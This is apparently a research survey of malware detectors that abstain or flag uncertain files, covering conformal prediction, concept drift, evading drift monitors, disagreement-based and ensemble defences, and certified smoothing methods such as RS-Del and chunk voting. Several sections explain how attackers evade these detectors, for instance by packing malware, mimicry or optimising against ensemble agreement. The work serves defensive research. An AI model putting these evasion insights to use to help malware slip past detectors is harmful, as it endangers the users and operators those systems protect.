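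The F1 score of zero on rejected apps shows only that the SVM would have detected none of the rejected malware, because F1 ignores benign apps that a detector correctly calls benign. Barbero and colleagues overstate the result when they interpret it as proof that the SVM would have misclassified every rejected app. In Jordaney's test, the SVM also missed all the rejected malware but correctly classified all 241 rejected benign apps. F1 does not count the reviews wasted on such apps.

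Barbero and colleagues also ran a test on PDFs that is closer to Smutz and Stavrou's method. They trained a random forest on Hidost's features and measured nonconformity by the share of trees that disagreed with the verdict. The files spanned only five weeks in 2012, so they changed little. The F1 score on kept files reached 1.0, and nearly all the rejected verdicts were wrong. Rejecting by probability also worked much better than it had on Android, although it rejected too few files. Disagreement among trees can evidently work well as a nonconformity measure when the files stay similar, but this test is weak evidence of how well it would work over several years.

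### Why the guarantee lapses

Transcend's p-values come from conformal prediction. A conformal predictor gives each file a set of possible labels, leaving out those whose p-values fall below a chosen level ε. The set is mathematically guaranteed to include the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The guarantee requires the new app to be exchangeable with the calibration apps, meaning that every order of the apps is equally likely. Suppose there are 99 malicious calibration apps and one new malicious app. If they are exchangeable, the new app is equally likely to have any rank when the 100 are sorted by strangeness, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. A predictor that leaves out the malicious label only for those five will therefore be wrong for 5% of new malicious apps.

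This argument fails under concept drift. A malicious app from 2018 may use functions that didn't exist in 2014, so it could have a 60% chance of being among the five strangest instead of 5%. Barbero and colleagues found that CP-Reject, an earlier method that applies conformal prediction directly, could not separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones on the Android data. It did much better on the PDFs, where there was little drift.

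Transcend uses the failure as a signal, since low credibility suggests that a new app doesn't belong with the calibration apps. But an app can have high credibility without belonging with them. In the worked example, an attacker who lowers a malicious app's vote share to 1% gives it a credibility of 0.8, the same as an ordinary benign app. Attackers choose their files after the calibration and to get a particular result, so those files need not rank randomly among the calibration apps. A new family that looks benign in every feature would also get through, even if the attacker didn't know about the detector.

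Even without drift or attacks, the conformal guarantee covers only how often the set of labels includes the true one, not what share of the verdicts Transcend keeps will be right.

### Rejection on apps from 2021 to 2024

More recent tests suggest that abstaining often helps less than the Transcendent results imply. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared ten Android detectors and four versions of Transcendent on apps from 2021 to 2024. After training on a year of data, each detector received labels for 50 to 400 apps a month and could reject about the same number. The rejection thresholds were based on scores from the previous six months and needed no labels.

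For most of the detectors, rejecting apps lowered the F1 score on the apps they kept. This can happen when a detector assigns lower confidence to malware it detects than to malware it misses. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 malicious apps and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.78. If it then rejects 30 of the malicious apps it had detected, 5 it had missed and 2 of the false alarms, the score on the remaining apps falls to 0.71. Reviewers would receive 35 malicious apps, 30 of which the detector would have blocked without them.

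Rejection improved all four versions of Transcendent and one of the other ten detectors at every budget. The detector with the highest F1 score was never the one whose confidence best separated right verdicts from wrong ones. An operator who picks a detector by its F1 score may therefore get one whose confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain.

Herzog and colleagues also examined CADE, which measures how far an app is from the centre of each class and relies on errors lying far from those centres. On these apps, errors were concentrated at ordinary distances, which would not trigger abstention. The drifting malware had moved towards familiar apps in the feature space, much like Drebin's family Q.

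F1 scores on this collection declined over time for every method and labelling budget, even with monthly updates. The decline was severe here, mild on the collection that Barbero and colleagues had used, and absent on two others, so a detector's apparent resistance to drift depends heavily on the test data.

*DRMD* uses reinforcement learning to train a detector that classifies each app as benign or malicious, or abstains by rejecting it. If it rejects an app that it would have classified correctly, the penalty is ten times the reward for the correct verdict, plus a fixed penalty. If it would have been wrong, the reward for rejecting the app is only a tenth of the penalty avoided, minus the same fixed penalty. These values discourage unnecessary reviews, but an operator who weighs errors and reviews differently would have to retrain the detector.

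The researchers tested it on Android apps from two periods, 2014 to 2018 and 2021 to 2023, each with two feature sets. Without rejection, its F1 score was on average 5.2 points higher, on a scale of 100, than that of the best conventional detector. With rejection, the average advantage was 14.5 points. The results varied widely, and without rejection it scored 3.7 points below the best alternative on the newer apps with Drebin's features. None of these tests included an attacker trying to influence the rejections.

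### Hiding from drift monitors

An operator can also watch for drift across all incoming files instead of judging each one. A drift monitor compares the detector's recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if their distribution has changed. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) studied whether attackers could evade a detector without setting off such an alarm.

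The attack targeted a neural network trained on Windows programs, with full knowledge of the network. It lowered a file's malware score while penalizing changes that made the file less similar to the original. One measure used to compare the network's scores for the malware before and after the changes was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of original and modified files that fall below that score.

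| Attack | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity penalty | 0.018 | No |
| Penalty on the distance from the original file | 0.012 | No |
| Penalty on differences between groups of files (linear version) | 0.087 | Yes |

The distance penalty reduced the signal by about a third, while the group penalty made it much larger. But even without a penalty, the attack didn't raise an alarm, probably because the changes were so small. A statistic of 0.012 means the share of malware below the detection threshold can have risen by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the attack with the weakest signal cannot have gained many benign verdicts. When Acharya and Zhang allowed larger changes, the attacks succeeded more often but also left a stronger signal.

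Real monitors are easier to avoid than this comparison suggests. Acharya and Zhang compared only malicious files, but an operator doesn't know in advance which files those are. If 500 evasive files arrive among 100,000 others, they can shift the overall distribution by only about half a percentage point, even if every one of them gets a benign verdict. A small campaign could be lost in ordinary variation without any similarity penalty. (The attacks also changed numerical features instead of actual programs, so they don't show that working malware could follow the same path.)

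Regular updates don't remove the problem. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests AdvDA, a Windows detector that adapts to drift by learning features that look alike in old and new files. An attacker with full access to the detector evaded it every time by changing the features directly. MalGuise, an attack that modified real programs using only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time.

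Training on altered files reduced those rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, respectively. However, training against one attack gave no protection from the other. Adding altered versions of the older malware to the training data lowered MalGuise's success from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it reduced detection of ordinary malware by 32% to 44%.

Like EvadeML, MalGuise stops as soon as a file crosses the detector's single threshold, so a detector with an uncertain band might have sent some of the files that evaded detection to review.

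## Disagreement and uncertainty in later detectors under attack

PDFrate's uncertain verdict relies on disagreement among the trees of one random forest. Later researchers looked for similar signals in sources such as altered copies of a detector and the probabilities that neural networks produce. Some of these signals helped with merely unfamiliar files, but they often failed on files designed to evade detection.

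### Seven hundred copies of a PDF detector

Chao Liu's *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method For Malicious PDFs* describes a detector based on the idea that an evasive PDF is usually tailored to one particular model. A file that fools one classifier may also fool a similar one, but some classifiers in a large enough set of similar ones should catch it. An ordinary benign file should get the same verdict from nearly all of them.

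The system starts with one trained detector. It varies the training settings of six common kinds of classifier, including SVMs, decision trees and random forests, to produce 700 altered models. For each PDF, it calculates the share of these models that reverse the original verdict, called the prediction inversion rate. If the original verdict was benign and the rate exceeds m·P, the system calls the file malicious. Here P is the average rate for benign files and m is an adjustable factor.

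When the original verdict is benign, the inversion rate is the vote share of the 700 models. The method therefore resembles Smutz and Stavrou's, but it has no uncertain verdict, so a benign PDF that splits the vote becomes a false positive instead of being sent for review.

Liu discusses mimicry, reverse mimicry, flawed documents, gradient descent and EvadeML, and reports that benign files had a much lower average inversion rate than any type of attack file. In the talk, Liu doesn't mention an adaptive attack or give the share of benign files that the system flagged, and that share can't be calculated from the averages. Suppose P is 2% and m is 5, so the system flags files with an inversion rate of 10% or more. If every benign file had a rate of 2%, the system would flag none of them. If a fifth of them had a rate of 10% and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would still be 2%, but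 the system would flag that fifth.

It is also unclear how much the 700 models contribute. The system filters out flawed documents and some mimicry files before classification, and Liu credits its success partly to better parsing and a wider range of features. The basic idea also has a weakness, because files that evade one detector often fool others. Many of the PDFs that EvadeML made to evade Hidost also fooled PDFrate, which uses different features. Altered copies that use the same features should be easier to fool together.

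### Optimising for a wrong answer and agreement

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested a disagreement check against an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and tries to pass the check. They worked with image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing pixels slightly.

One of the defences was feature squeezing, from the researchers behind EvadeML. It runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Against attackers who ignored the defence, it separated attacked images of handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.74% accuracy.

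He and colleagues looked for an image x′ close to the original x that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c·J(x′)

The first term measures the change to the image, J is a penalty that falls as the classifier approaches a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between them. The attack applied the penalty to both the original and the smoothed version, and kept only misclassified images with low disagreement. It succeeded on every image tested. On small colour photographs, the average disagreement was 0.168 for attacked images and 0.225 for clean ones, so lowering the rejection threshold would probably have rejected many clean images before it stopped the attack.

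A second defence combined a general classifier for all ten digits with 20 specialists that each covered only some of them. It accepted a digit only if every classifier able to choose that digit voted for it. The attack added up the penalties for all the relevant classifiers. It again succeeded on every image, with unanimous votes and higher confidence than clean images received on average. The change needed was only 6% larger than for a single classifier.

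The third defence rejected an image if any of three unrelated detectors flagged it. Evading all three required 60% more change than attacking an undefended classifier, but the change was still too small to see. Images designed to evade one detector often evaded the others too. He and colleagues don't report how many clean images any of these defences rejected, so the results don't show how much protection an operator would gain from a larger review queue.

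The same approach threatens any signal based on disagreement, because classifiers that all give the same wrong answer don't disagree. Suppose two classifiers each give a malicious PDF 3 points for its script and label a file benign if its score is below zero. The first subtracts a point for every font, and the second for every image. Adding four fonts fools only the first classifier, so the vote splits and the file goes to review. Adding four fonts and four images fools both, and the detector confidently labels the file benign.

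More classifiers can make such a file harder to build. But the detector has to give ordinary benign files lopsided votes to keep the queue from overflowing, so there must be many combinations of features that nearly all the classifiers accept. The attacker needs only one working malicious file with such a combination. If the second classifier ignored everything the attacker could change, the attack would fail, however many fonts the file had. The protection therefore depends more on what attackers can change than on the number of votes. To guarantee protection, a detector would have to limit how far any permitted change could move the vote, as the smoothed detectors in the next section aim to do.

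Malware is harder to modify than an image, since the file has to keep working and changing one feature often changes others. But an image attacker has to keep the changes invisible, while Mimicus could make a PDF almost ten times as large without changing what the reader saw. The success rates on images therefore don't predict how often the attack would work on malware.

### Mixed attacks on Android ensembles

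*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) tested six Android detectors, none of which could abstain, against 26 attacks. One was an ordinary neural network, and three were networks hardened by adversarial training, which adds modified malware to the training data. The other two were hardened ensembles that combined their members' raw scores instead of counting votes, so an attacker could calculate a gradient for the whole ensemble.

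The strongest attacks were mixtures. For each app, the attacker tried several methods, kept the most successful version and repeated the process from there.

Ensembles helped when their members were fairly robust, but combining weak members had no consistent effect. None of the six detectors withstood the mixed attacks or the attacks that imitated benign apps. This is consistent with the image results, although here the attackers had to preserve the malware's function.

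Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on benign apps, and combining hardened networks did not solve this. The detectors had no uncertain verdict, so they flagged some benign apps as malware instead of referring them for review. Li and Li found that a hardened ensemble gave more weight to less informative features, such as a component that displays Google ads. This may have made the ensemble harder to fool but worse at classifying ordinary apps.

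One mixed attack also noticeably reduced detection by VirusTotal's antivirus engines. Those engines differ from each other much more than the trees in a forest do, so the same modified file can evade several detectors even in a varied group.

### When attacked apps look certain

Neural networks produce a probability, so an operator could abstain whenever it is close to 50%. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on four Android detectors:

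- **DeepDrebin** checks which of the Drebin features an app has.
- **MultimodalNN** combines five kinds of features, including permissions, text strings and API calls.
- **DeepDroid** analyses the sequence of low-level instructions in an app's code.
- **Droidetec** analyses sequences of API calls.

They built six versions of each. One used the network's output unchanged, and another used temperature scaling, which rescales the output to fit a validation set. Two averaged ten predictions from one network, using either Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, or variational Bayesian inference, which draws its weights at random. The last two combined ten separately trained networks, one with a plain average and the other with a weighted average.

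The main measure of uncertainty was entropy, as in information-theoretic rough sets, but calculated from p, the probability that an app is malicious. Entropy is 0 when the detector is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A threshold of 0.81 makes an app uncertain when p is between 25% and 75%. Li and colleagues removed all apps with entropy above a chosen threshold and measured accuracy on the rest, so uncertain apps did not count as errors. They don't state what share of benign apps this removed.

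The uncertainty estimates helped somewhat on unfamiliar apps. The unmodified DeepDrebin was 99.28% accurate on apps from its own collection but only 63.96% accurate on apps from another source. Variational Bayesian inference raised accuracy on the unfamiliar apps to 82.69% without abstaining. Removing uncertain apps improved several detectors further. But the unmodified networks gave many unfamiliar apps an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold can remove those apps without removing all the others too.

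Accuracy on the remaining apps could also be misleading. On newer apps, most of them benign, one version of MultimodalNN seemed to do very well after abstaining. It classified most of the benign apps correctly but did poorly on the malicious ones until the entropy threshold approached 0.9.

For the attack test, Li and colleagues modified 1,100 malicious apps to fool a surrogate of DeepDrebin. They used a mimicry attack and a mixed gradient attack, neither of which targeted the uncertainty estimates. The table gives detection rates without abstention.

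| Detector | Version | No attack | Gradient attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Unmodified | 96.09% | 0% | 66.09% |
| DeepDrebin | Ten networks | 96.00% | 0% | 64.82% |
| MultimodalNN | Unmodified | 97.82% | 0% | 87.64% |
| MultimodalNN | Ten networks | 97.45% | 0% | 88.09% |
| DeepDroid | Unmodified | 91.55% | 85.45% | 86.09% |
| DeepDroid | Ten networks | 92.55% | 90.64% | 89.55% |
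| Droidetec | Unmodified | 98.08% | 66.03% | 88.80% |
| Droidetec | Ten networks | 99.18% | 80.87% | 96.17% |

With the gradient attack, every app evaded every version of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. The attack also made the detectors extremely confident that the apps were benign. With ten DeepDrebin networks, the average probability that an attacked app was malicious was close to zero. For the average to be that low, all ten networks must have given very low probabilities, so there was almost no disagreement among them.

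The published error measures show that an uncertain band from 25% to 75% would have helped little. Let p be the predicted probability that an app is malicious. Because all the attacked apps are malicious, the calibration error is the average of 1 − p, and the Brier score, another measure of error, is the average of (1 − p)². Their difference is the average of p(1 − p), and for any app in the band, p(1 − p) is at least 0.1875. For DeepDrebin with temperature scaling, which gave the least extreme probabilities, the two errors were 0.992 and 0.985. The difference of 0.007 means that at most about 4% of the attacked apps can have fallen in the band. With ten networks, the limit is below 1%.

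Mimicry was less effective, but it also produced confident mistakes. The unmodified DeepDrebin called 34% of the mimicry apps benign, and by the same calculation, at most about 10% of all the apps fell in the band. About a quarter must therefore have received a confident benign verdict. Variational Bayesian inference gave less extreme probabilities, so a band might have caught more of the apps this method missed, but the averages don't show how many.

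DeepDroid and Droidetec resisted the attack better because it targeted features that they don't use directly. This suggests that disagreement between detectors with different features could be more useful than disagreement between copies of one detector. If an operator had run the unmodified DeepDrebin and DeepDroid together and reviewed every app on which they disagreed, 85% of the gradient attack's apps would have gone to review. On ordinary apps from the training collection, the two detectors had false positive rates of 0.31% and 0.69%, so they could have disagreed on at most 1% of benign apps.

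Li and colleagues did not test this combination, and an adaptive attacker would try to fool both detectors. The researchers had found no effective way to attack DeepDroid directly, but REPLICANT later evaded many kinds of Android detector by inserting code from benign apps. Using different features probably makes it harder for an attacker to get both detectors to agree, though the 2021 results don't show how much harder.

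### Abstaining on packed Windows programs

Uncertain verdicts can also cause problems when nobody is attacking the detector. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) trained a detector that combined boosted trees with ten neural networks, using EMBER files from 2017 and 2018. They tested it on files from the same collection, newer files from the BODMAS collection and packed programs from the UCSB collection. Packing compresses or encrypts a program until it runs. Malware authors use it to hide code, but legitimate developers also use it to protect theirs.

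They compared three measures of uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the ten networks' separate predictions. The entropy of the expected prediction first averages the ten probabilities and then calculates the entropy. Knowledge uncertainty is the second measure minus the first, and it reflects disagreement among the networks. Some invented cases show the difference:

| Probabilities from the ten networks | Expected entropy | Entropy of the average | Knowledge uncertainty |
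|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five 0%, five 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

All three measures are low in the last case, which is what the gradient attack on DeepDrebin produced.

Yumlembam and colleagues used these measures both directly and in conformal evaluation, which compares each new file with calibration files as Transcend does. Their main claim is that, on the packed programs, conformal evaluation accepted 22.8% of the detector's wrong verdicts when it was based on the detector's probability, but 16.1% when it was based on expected entropy.

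The improvement looks much less useful in the detailed counts. Without abstaining, the detector called 84% of the benign packed programs malicious but missed only 1% of the malware. The paper's summary table suggests the opposite, apparently because it swaps precision and recall. The next table shows what each method did with these verdicts. The accuracy figures exclude uncertain files.

| | No abstaining | Probability threshold | Conformal, probability | Conformal, expected entropy |
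|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 100% | 73.9% | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 100% | 52.0% | 22.8% | 16.1% |
| Accuracy of accepted verdicts | 71.8% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Benign files uncertain | 0% | 47.6% | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| Malicious files called benign | 2,000 | 23 | 39 | 142 |

Expected entropy led to fewer wrong verdicts than probability because it led to fewer definite verdicts overall. Its verdicts were slightly less accurate. Sending a random 31% of the probability version's accepted files to review would have left the same number of definite verdicts, with slightly fewer mistakes than the entropy version made. The entropy version also let more malware through, 142 files compared with 39.

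The queues were large even on more familiar files. The table gives the share of benign files that each method marked as uncertain.

| Test files | Probability threshold | Conformal, probability | Conformal, expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 11.3% | 8.7% | 18.4% |
| BODMAS | 28.3% | 23.4% | about 36% |
| UCSB (packed) | 47.6% | 71.7% | 81.4% |

PDFrate's University classifier marked only 0.46% of benign campus PDFs as uncertain. The Windows detector was about 99% accurate on BODMAS without abstaining, yet each method sent more than a fifth of the benign files to review.

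The way Yumlembam and colleagues chose the thresholds partly explains this. They maximised the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of right verdicts accepted and the share of wrong verdicts rejected. On the EMBER test files, there were about 206 right verdicts for every wrong one. Rejecting 1% of the right verdicts therefore creates about 3,085 unnecessary reviews, while rejecting 1% of the wrong ones prevents 15 errors. When the two percentages are similar, these changes have about equal weight in the formula, so preventing one error offsets roughly 200 unnecessary reviews. Oddly, this number rises as the detector becomes more accurate.

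Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how common malware is. Under the earlier invented costs (1 for a review, 10 for blocking a benign file and 100 for missing a malicious one), the probability threshold lowers the total cost on BODMAS, where 43% of the files are malicious, from 41,740 to 28,364. With the same error rates but only 273 malicious files in 100,000, as on the campus network, abstaining would raise the cost from about 12,500 to about 28,900.

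Attackers may be able to exploit this detector's uncertain verdict easily by packing their malware, although the packed programs were not designed to evade it. Without abstaining, the detector would have blocked 99% of the packed malware. Conformal evaluation with expected entropy sent 66% of it to review instead, along with more than four fifths of the harmless packed programs. If reviewers couldn't keep up and released files unchecked, much of that malware would get through.

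## Smoothed detectors that abstain and carry a guarantee

A smoothed detector makes many altered or partial copies of a file, runs the same classifier on each copy and counts how many it calls malicious. One set of decoys can influence every tree in PDFrate, but many of a smoothed detector's copies leave out whatever the attacker changed, so the votes on those copies stay the same. This limits how far any small change can move the vote share. The detector can then issue a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the file up to a certain size would alter its verdict.

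### Voting on random copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. The method deletes each byte of a file at random, often with a probability of 99.5%, and MalConv classifies what is left. MalConv is trained on files reduced in this way so that it can make a rough guess from the few bytes that remain.

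A file has far too many possible copies to classify them all, so RS-Del uses samples:

1. It classifies 1,000 random copies and takes the leading class as its provisional verdict.
2. It classifies another 4,000 copies and calculates a lower confidence bound on that class's true vote share. The method sets this bound too high at most 5% of the time.
3. It abstains if the bound is below one half. Otherwise it returns the verdict and the size of change it can certify.

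To work out that size, suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. If p is the deletion probability, a random copy loses all r of them with probability pʳ, and the vote on such a copy can't be affected. The attack can therefore change at most 1 − pʳ of the votes. If μ is the lower bound on the leading share, the verdict is safe as long as

μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts or deletes bytes. With 99.5% deletion, it works out as follows:

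| Votes for the leading class | Lower bound | Certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,040 of 4,000 (51%) | 49.7% | None (the detector abstains) |
| 2,800 (70%) | 68.8% | 41 bytes |
| 3,600 (90%) | 89.2% | 99 bytes |
| 4,000 (100%) | 99.9% | 137 bytes |

The detector abstains only when the leading class has less than about 51.3% of the votes, so its uncertain band is far narrower than PDFrate's, which runs from 25% to 75%.

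### How much RS-Del can certify

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on 13,904 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. They tuned each detector to a false positive rate of 0.5% on these same programs, so the rate could differ on new ones.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Uncertain rate | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 0.2% | 6 bytes |
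| 99% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 0.2% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 688 bytes |

At 99.5% deletion, accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of malware missed rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. On a second collection, from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at 99% deletion.

Certified accuracy is the share of all test files that get a correct verdict with a large enough certificate, so abstentions count against it. With 99.5% deletion, certified accuracy was 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. Abstentions hardly affect the false positive rate, which would be about 0.9% even if every abstention were on a benign file and counted as an error.

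The guarantee can also be stronger for one class than the other. When Huang and colleagues required only 5% of the votes for a malicious verdict, and retuned MalConv to keep false positives at 0.5%, the median certified change rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for benign ones. This trade-off is sensible because attackers rarely want a benign file blocked.

The certificates are still small compared with real attacks. At the 97% deletion rate used for the next table, RS-Del's median certificate is only 22 bytes. The table gives the share of malicious files that evaded each detector.

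| What the attack changes | Median size | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Location of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Added sections from benign programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The two attacks small enough for a certificate to matter barely worked on the undefended network. The others changed far more than RS-Del can certify, and RS-Del sometimes did worse against them than ordinary MalConv did. The last two results reversed on the VirusTotal files, where RS-Del helped against changes to unused space but attacks that added sections evaded it every time.

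A successor, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), varies the deletion rate with the length of the input. It reports much larger guarantees, but for text classification rather than malware detection.

### Voting on fixed chunks

Another approach is to cut the file into chunks and classify each one separately. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) used chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes and took a majority vote. The detector can classify every chunk, so it needs no random sample or confidence bound.

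At worst, altering a chunk moves one vote from malicious to benign, which reduces the margin by two. An attack that touches at most k chunks can therefore shift the margin by at most 2k. Take a file with 70 malicious votes and 30 benign ones, a margin of 40:

| Chunks altered | Worst possible vote | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 to 45 | Malicious |
| 19 | 51 to 49 | Malicious |
| 20 | 50 to 50 | Tie |
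| 21 | 49 to 51 | Benign |

The verdict holds with 15 altered chunks, but 20 could produce a tie. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a similar detector based on MalConv, therefore requires a margin greater than 2k. Gibert and colleagues count a tie as malicious, so their guarantee still holds at 20 altered chunks and ends at 21.

With 512-byte chunks, tolerating 15 altered chunks covers any continuous stretch of up to 7,168 bytes. For a file with 70% of the votes, RS-Del would certify only 41 bytes, but those bytes could be anywhere in the file. Changing one byte in each of 21 chunks would exhaust the chunk guarantee.

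Inserting content does less damage than overwriting it, because each new chunk can add a benign vote without removing a malicious one. An insertion would normally shift everything after it into different chunks. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding each section of the program to start at a chunk boundary.

They used 77,102 Windows programs of up to one megabyte from the BODMAS collection and kept the newest for testing. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's accuracy was 96.06%, compared with 96.96% for the ordinary version. Its certified accuracy depended on the size of the change relative to the file:

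| Size of change | Overwritten content | Inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These certificates are far larger than RS-Del's. However, Gibert and colleagues report accuracy rather than a false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how many harmless programs the detector would block.

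DRSM's results are more modest. Saha and colleagues tested it on Windows programs from 2022, including benign ones they collected from download sites because training on too narrow a range of benign files can cause many false positives. DRSM was 98.18% accurate, close to ordinary MalConv's 98.61%, but its certified accuracy was at most 53.97%. They trained several versions of DRSM, so the 98.18% and 53.97% may come from different versions.

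Neither chunk detector abstains, but an operator could add an uncertain band. With a band from 25% to 75% malicious votes, the file with 70 malicious votes would go to review, and an attacker would have to alter at least 46 chunks, instead of 21, to get a benign verdict. Benign programs whose votes fall within the band would also go to review. This could happen fairly often, since Gibert and colleagues found that single chunks are harder to classify than whole files.

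### A certificate for features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) applies smoothing to a program's features instead of its bytes. The detector represents each program as 2,381 numbers, divided into groups of about 50. To make an altered copy of the program's features, it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds noise to a tenth of the remaining numbers. It classifies 50 of these copies and takes the majority vote.

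The detector certifies a verdict if the 99.9% lower confidence bound on the leading class's vote share exceeds one half. In the paper's example, 90 votes out of 100 give a bound of about 78%. With only 50 copies, the leading class needs about 36 votes, or 72%, for a certificate. Below that level, the detector still returns the majority verdict, but without a certificate. If it abstained instead, its abstention band would be nearly as wide as PDFrate's.

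On ordinary files, the detector was 99.81% accurate, compared with 99.75% without smoothing. Its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.25%, with every file receiving a definite verdict.

The guarantee itself is doubtful. Giri and colleagues calculate the certified distance as

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level, p is the lower bound on the vote share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, sets out, this kind of formula assumes noise on the whole input. Here, any given feature reaches the classifier unchanged in about 72% of the copies (80% of groups kept, 90% of their features without noise). If one of the classifier's tests falls just between the old and new values of that feature, even a tiny change could flip most of the votes.

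The distance is also hard to relate to a real file. In the example, R is about 0.23. File size is one of the features, so unless the detector rescales it, adding a single byte changes it by 1, which is more than R.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Giri and colleagues used a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed detector caught 99.86%, so there was little evasion for smoothing to prevent. A large gap appeared only when they also added random noise to the features. At the highest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and the researchers didn't choose the changes to defeat its vote.

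### Smoothed detectors in a common benchmark

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same Windows programs and attacked them by modifying malware, with changes ranging from small header edits to megabytes of added content. The robustness score below runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much malware each detector still caught as the changes grew.

| Neural network | Ordinary | Random deletion | Fixed-size chunks |
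|---|---|---|---|
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Smoothing helped the two weakest networks and made the other two less robust, even though the test favored the smoothed versions. Attacking them directly took too much computation, so they were tested only on files made to evade other detectors.

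Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. Ponte and colleagues tuned the ordinary detectors to a false positive rate of 1% but left the smoothed ones to decide by simple majority vote, because they thought tuning might interfere with the certificates. Huang and colleagues had avoided this problem by tuning the classifier before the vote.

Random copies are also slow to process. The benchmark's speed scores imply that MalConv takes about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, and about 1.7 seconds with random deletion. At those speeds, 100,000 files would take about half an hour without random deletion and almost two days with it. Fixed-size chunks add no noticeable delay.

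*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a faster check that approximates a certificate that is slow to compute, and limits how often the check wrongly approves a file. The limit applies on average rather than to each file, so it may not hold for files an attacker has selected.

### Changes outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only changes up to its stated size. The attack that added benign sections to RS-Del's test files inserted a median of 2.1 MB, roughly eight times the size of a typical test file. The chunk guarantee would not have covered this attack either, because it holds only while the added content is smaller than the original file. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that detection dropped sharply once the added content exceeded that size.

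Repacking a program can change nearly all of its bytes. The original file's certificate then no longer applies, and the detector has to classify the packed version anew. If it calls a packed malicious program benign, it may also certify that wrong verdict. Ponte and colleagues used only unpacked programs in their attacks, so their robustness scores don't measure this risk.

The guarantee can also help the attacker, because a certified verdict is stable but can still be wrong. Suppose a harmless file has 95 benign chunks and 5 that look malicious. Its benign verdict is certified against changes to 44 chunks, so an attacker who replaces 44 chunks with malware is certain to get a benign verdict. This is the situation in reverse mimicry. Lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict would help, as it did in RS-Del, but only if the classifier can recognise the payload in the chunks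 or copies that contain it.

### A thin margin is different from an unfamiliar file

RS-Del abstains when it has too few votes to establish with confidence which class is ahead. Classifying more copies usually resolves this. With 40,000 copies instead of 4,000, the uncertain band would shrink to about 49.6–50.4% of the votes. Adding trees to PDFrate would not narrow its band in the same way, because the operator sets that band's edges and the trees may disagree however many there are.

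Transcend's credibility score directly measures whether a file resembles known examples, but neither kind of vote does. An entirely new kind of program could get the same vote on every copy, which earns the largest possible certificate, and still have very low credibility. The votes on a familiar type of program could split evenly, leaving it with no certificate.

This makes RS-Del's abstentions a poor way to choose files for review. With 99.5% deletion, it abstained on about 28 of the 13,904 test files but missed about 470 malicious ones, so nearly all the missed malware got a definite benign verdict. An operator could instead review every file without a 128-byte certificate. But the files sent to review would then include correctly classified ones amounting to at least 5.5% of the test set, and any missed malware whose benign verdict had a large enough certificate would still get through.
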